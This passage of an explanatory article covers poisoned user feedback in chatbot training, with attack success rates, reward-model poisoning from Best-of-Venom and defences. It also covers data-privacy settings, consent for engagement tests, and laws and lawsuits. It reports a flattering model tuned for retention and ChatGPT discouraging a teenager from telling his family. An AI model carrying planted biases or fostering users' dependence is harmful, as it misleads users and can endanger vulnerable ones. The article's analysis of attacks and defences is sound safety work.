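The multiple-choice figures are less alarming than they look. Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half of the time. At 51 per cent, the attacked model was choosing at about chance between the true statement and a false one it used to reject. People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented creatures or the news, the model gave its old answers. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time.

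The code result is the most worrying, because people use these models to write code. The attack only had to make the model favour a careless habit it already had, and Hillel and colleagues think this is why it worked so much better. A standard test of general knowledge showed no meaningful damage from any of the main attacks, so a company that relied on such tests would not have noticed them.

### Would it work against millions of voters?

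Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, which counts against the usual reassurance that honest votes will drown out dishonest ones. With 100 false votes on financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the fake story 73 per cent of the time. Their explanation is that the false votes all favour the same thing, while most honest votes are about other things and so don't counteract them. Williams and colleagues suspected the same of gameable users.

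But 10,000 votes is far fewer than the millions that a large company collects, and the company may not train on all of them. If it samples one vote in a hundred, an attacker who wants 100 false votes in the training data has to cast about 10,000. The training method also matters. Most of the tests used KTO. With direct preference optimisation, the poisoned option appeared in only 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, which somewhat overstates the similarity. Nobody has published a test on a large commercial chatbot, and such systems may have safeguards that open models lack.

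A large user base also protects some subjects much better than others. Thousands of people will vote honestly on answers about a famous city or a common illness, but perhaps three will vote on answers about the safety record of a small manufacturer. A competitor with a few dozen accounts could supply nearly all of the feedback on those answers.

A reward model might not filter out the attack. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model write favourably or unfavourably about targets such as Coca-Cola and Pfizer. They had privileged access and could insert whole pairs of replies into the data, so the study doesn't show what ordinary users could do. When about 5 per cent of one dataset's pairs were poisoned, the reward model preferred a favourable mention of the target in 95 per cent of comparisons with the reply people had originally chosen, up from 31 per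 cent. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 71.8 per cent. In most cases, further rounds of best-of-N training made the planted mentions more frequent.

### Defences against poisoned feedback

The simplest defence is to limit how many votes each account can contribute. In the sampling example, a limit of five would force the attacker to run 2,000 accounts to cast 10,000 votes. It would also reduce the influence of honest enthusiasts like group B. Fake accounts are cheap, though, so the limit works best if new accounts count for less or the company can tell which accounts are run by the same person or group.

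A company can also look for unusual patterns, such as accounts that vote only on one subject or a sudden run of approval for an answer that the chatbot rarely gives. Checking who voted may be more useful than reading the replies, because Baumgärtner and colleagues found their poisoned replies so similar to normal ones that they judged detection ineffective. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data did weaken their attack. Pattern checks work less well on sincere campaigns. If a politician's supporters all approve of flattering answers about their candidate, their votes may be honest, and the company has to decide whether an organised minority should count for more than people who didn't organise.

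The third defence is to review what changed. Engineers can put the same questions to the old and new checkpoints and read the answers that differ. They can't ask about every fact, but they can focus on the topics users voted on, because an attacker has to vote on something related to the target. Review takes time, which favours occasional offline updates over retraining every few hours. If the company uses feedback only for best-of-N at serving time, recovery is easier, since it just has to remove the poisoned reward model.

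### What companies tell users about their data

Users can influence a chatbot without meaning to, because their conversations may become training data whether or not they rate anything. The main consumer services now offer some control over this, but a rating usually overrides it:

| Service | Training on chats | What happens when a user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
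| Claude | If the user allows it | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off, and keeps reviewed material for up to three years |

The ChatGPT terms come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which also says the company excludes business customers from training by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company removes users' identities from feedback before using it. Apart from feedback, Anthropic says it keeps the chats of people who decline training for 30 days. Claude users can choose whether to allow training, but when Anthropic introduced the setting to existing users in 2025, the switch in the pop-up was already on.

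Gemini users who don't want Google to train on their chats have to find the setting and turn it off themselves, as BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* explains. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if a user with the setting off sends feedback, Google can still collect the past day's chats, along with any uploaded files and material from connected apps. Trained staff may read all of this, including chats unrelated to the feedback.

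Meta has offered less choice. When it began training on Europeans' data in 2025, it included their questions to Meta AI and let them object through a form, but American users had no equivalent. Later that year it announced that it would also use people's AI chats to choose the posts and ads they see, though not in the European Union or Britain. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for advertising.

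These settings mostly control the content of chats, but companies can also learn from other signals. Google keeps some information, including how often a person uses Gemini, until they delete their account. A user who keeps all their chats out of training can therefore still be counted in a retention test that a company uses to choose which version everyone gets.

The settings also affect whose feedback is used. If companies train mainly on feedback from people who leave the defaults alone, they'll hear less from privacy-minded users and those with confidential work. Excluding business customers protects employers' secrets but removes many of the people who can check an answer against their own expertise.

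### Does accepting the terms cover experiments on mood?

Companies have a reasonable case for running A/B tests without asking users each time. Every update is an experiment on users, and testing it on a few of them can reveal a fault before it reaches the rest. Asking permission to compare two fonts would be absurd, and if only volunteers took part, the results would have the same bias as the thumbs data.

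The case is weaker when a change is likely to affect people's emotions. In 2012 Facebook altered how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether their own posts would become happier or sadder. It relied on its data policy for their consent. When the results were published in 2014, the journal added a note of concern that people might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. A chatbot that talks to someone for hours about their life can affect their mood more directly than a change to their feed can.

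OpenAI has studied users both with and without asking them first. The 981 people in its trial with MIT had agreed to take part, while the users who tried HH, the flattering candidate model from April 2025, were in an ordinary product test that tracked how often they came back. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At those rates, a test on a million people who had not been asked to take part would include about 700 from the first group and 1,500 from the second.

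Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The company's staff had debated emotional dependence in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology and distressed users said they needed their companions to cope with depression. Some employees thought adults should be free to do as they liked.

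Accepting general terms about improving a service seems to be enough consent for a test of speed or layout. It isn't meaningful consent when users' greater attachment to the chatbot is a likely reason for better metrics, because people can't agree to a risk they haven't been told about. For such a test, a company could ask for volunteers, exclude minors, measure distress as well as return visits, and decide in advance what would stop the test. It would have to accept less precise results because the volunteers wouldn't be typical users.

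Users have little say after they give feedback either. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that people can't revise a rating once they've submitted it, even if the advice they praised turns out badly. Of the 152 respondents who had written comments to OpenAI, 11.2 per cent said they had heard back. The researchers want companies to hold a continuing dialogue with the public about what chatbots are for, rather than only collecting opinions on individual replies. Such a dialogue would be too slow for judging every update, but it could settle which signals a company may train on.

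### Which laws reach the training signal

Most of the legal attention has gone to users' data and to what chatbots say. Fewer measures touch the decision to reward a chatbot for hearts, long chats or return visits:

| Measure | Main concern | Does it reach the choice of signal? |
|---|---|---|
| European data protection law | Use of personal data | Partly, by limiting the data and its purposes |
| California's companion chatbot law | Disclosure, suicide and minors | No |
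| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Gathering information from companies | It can ask about the signal but sets no rules |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Dependence and consent | Yes, through the system's design goals |
| Lawsuits over ChatGPT | Responsibility for harm | Possibly, if courts treat the signal as part of the design |

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on consent to train on Gemini users' audio, but on "legitimate interests" to improve its models with their chats. Legitimate interests don't require the user's permission, but the company must weigh its interests against the user's, and users can object. A regulator could decide that training a companion chatbot to increase users' attachment to it fails this balancing test, even if training it to be accurate passes.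 Health information has stronger protection, which matters when people treat a chatbot as a therapist. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly for lacking a valid legal basis, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its system. But a company that holds its data lawfully is still largely free to choose what it trains its models to optimise.

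The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the effects of training. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion, but it would still be hard to prove that a particular chatbot distorted a particular person's behaviour.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must make clear that the user is talking to a machine if someone could reasonably think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind users they know are minors to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and features that encourage more use. Legislators removed that requirement,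 so a company can comply with the law and still train its chatbot to maximise retention.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. Regulators might learn from the answers which signals the companies use, and could use that information in later enforcement. Chai, which has published the most about training for engagement, wasn't among the seven.

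China's draft rules, published in December 2025, are the most direct. They would forbid providers of human-like AI from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would require separate consent before training on users' conversations. A reward for longer chats could be evidence of such a goal. Companies would presumably reply that people come back to things that help them. An OpenAI spokesperson has already told the Times that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". A regulator would need more evidence than the return rate to tell usefulness from dependence.

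Lawsuits may be more informative than the regulations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. The family argues that OpenAI designed the product to foster dependence. California courts can judge a design partly by weighing its risks against its benefits and considering whether a safer alternative was practical. They could include the choice of training signal in that assessment. A federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims in a similar case against Character.AI to go ahead in May 2025, without deciding whether they were right.

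Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents, including reward weights and test results that OpenAI has never published. They would need these to connect a reward signal to a death. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the thumbs reward added in that update can't have contributed. His family would have to show what shaped the earlier versions he used.
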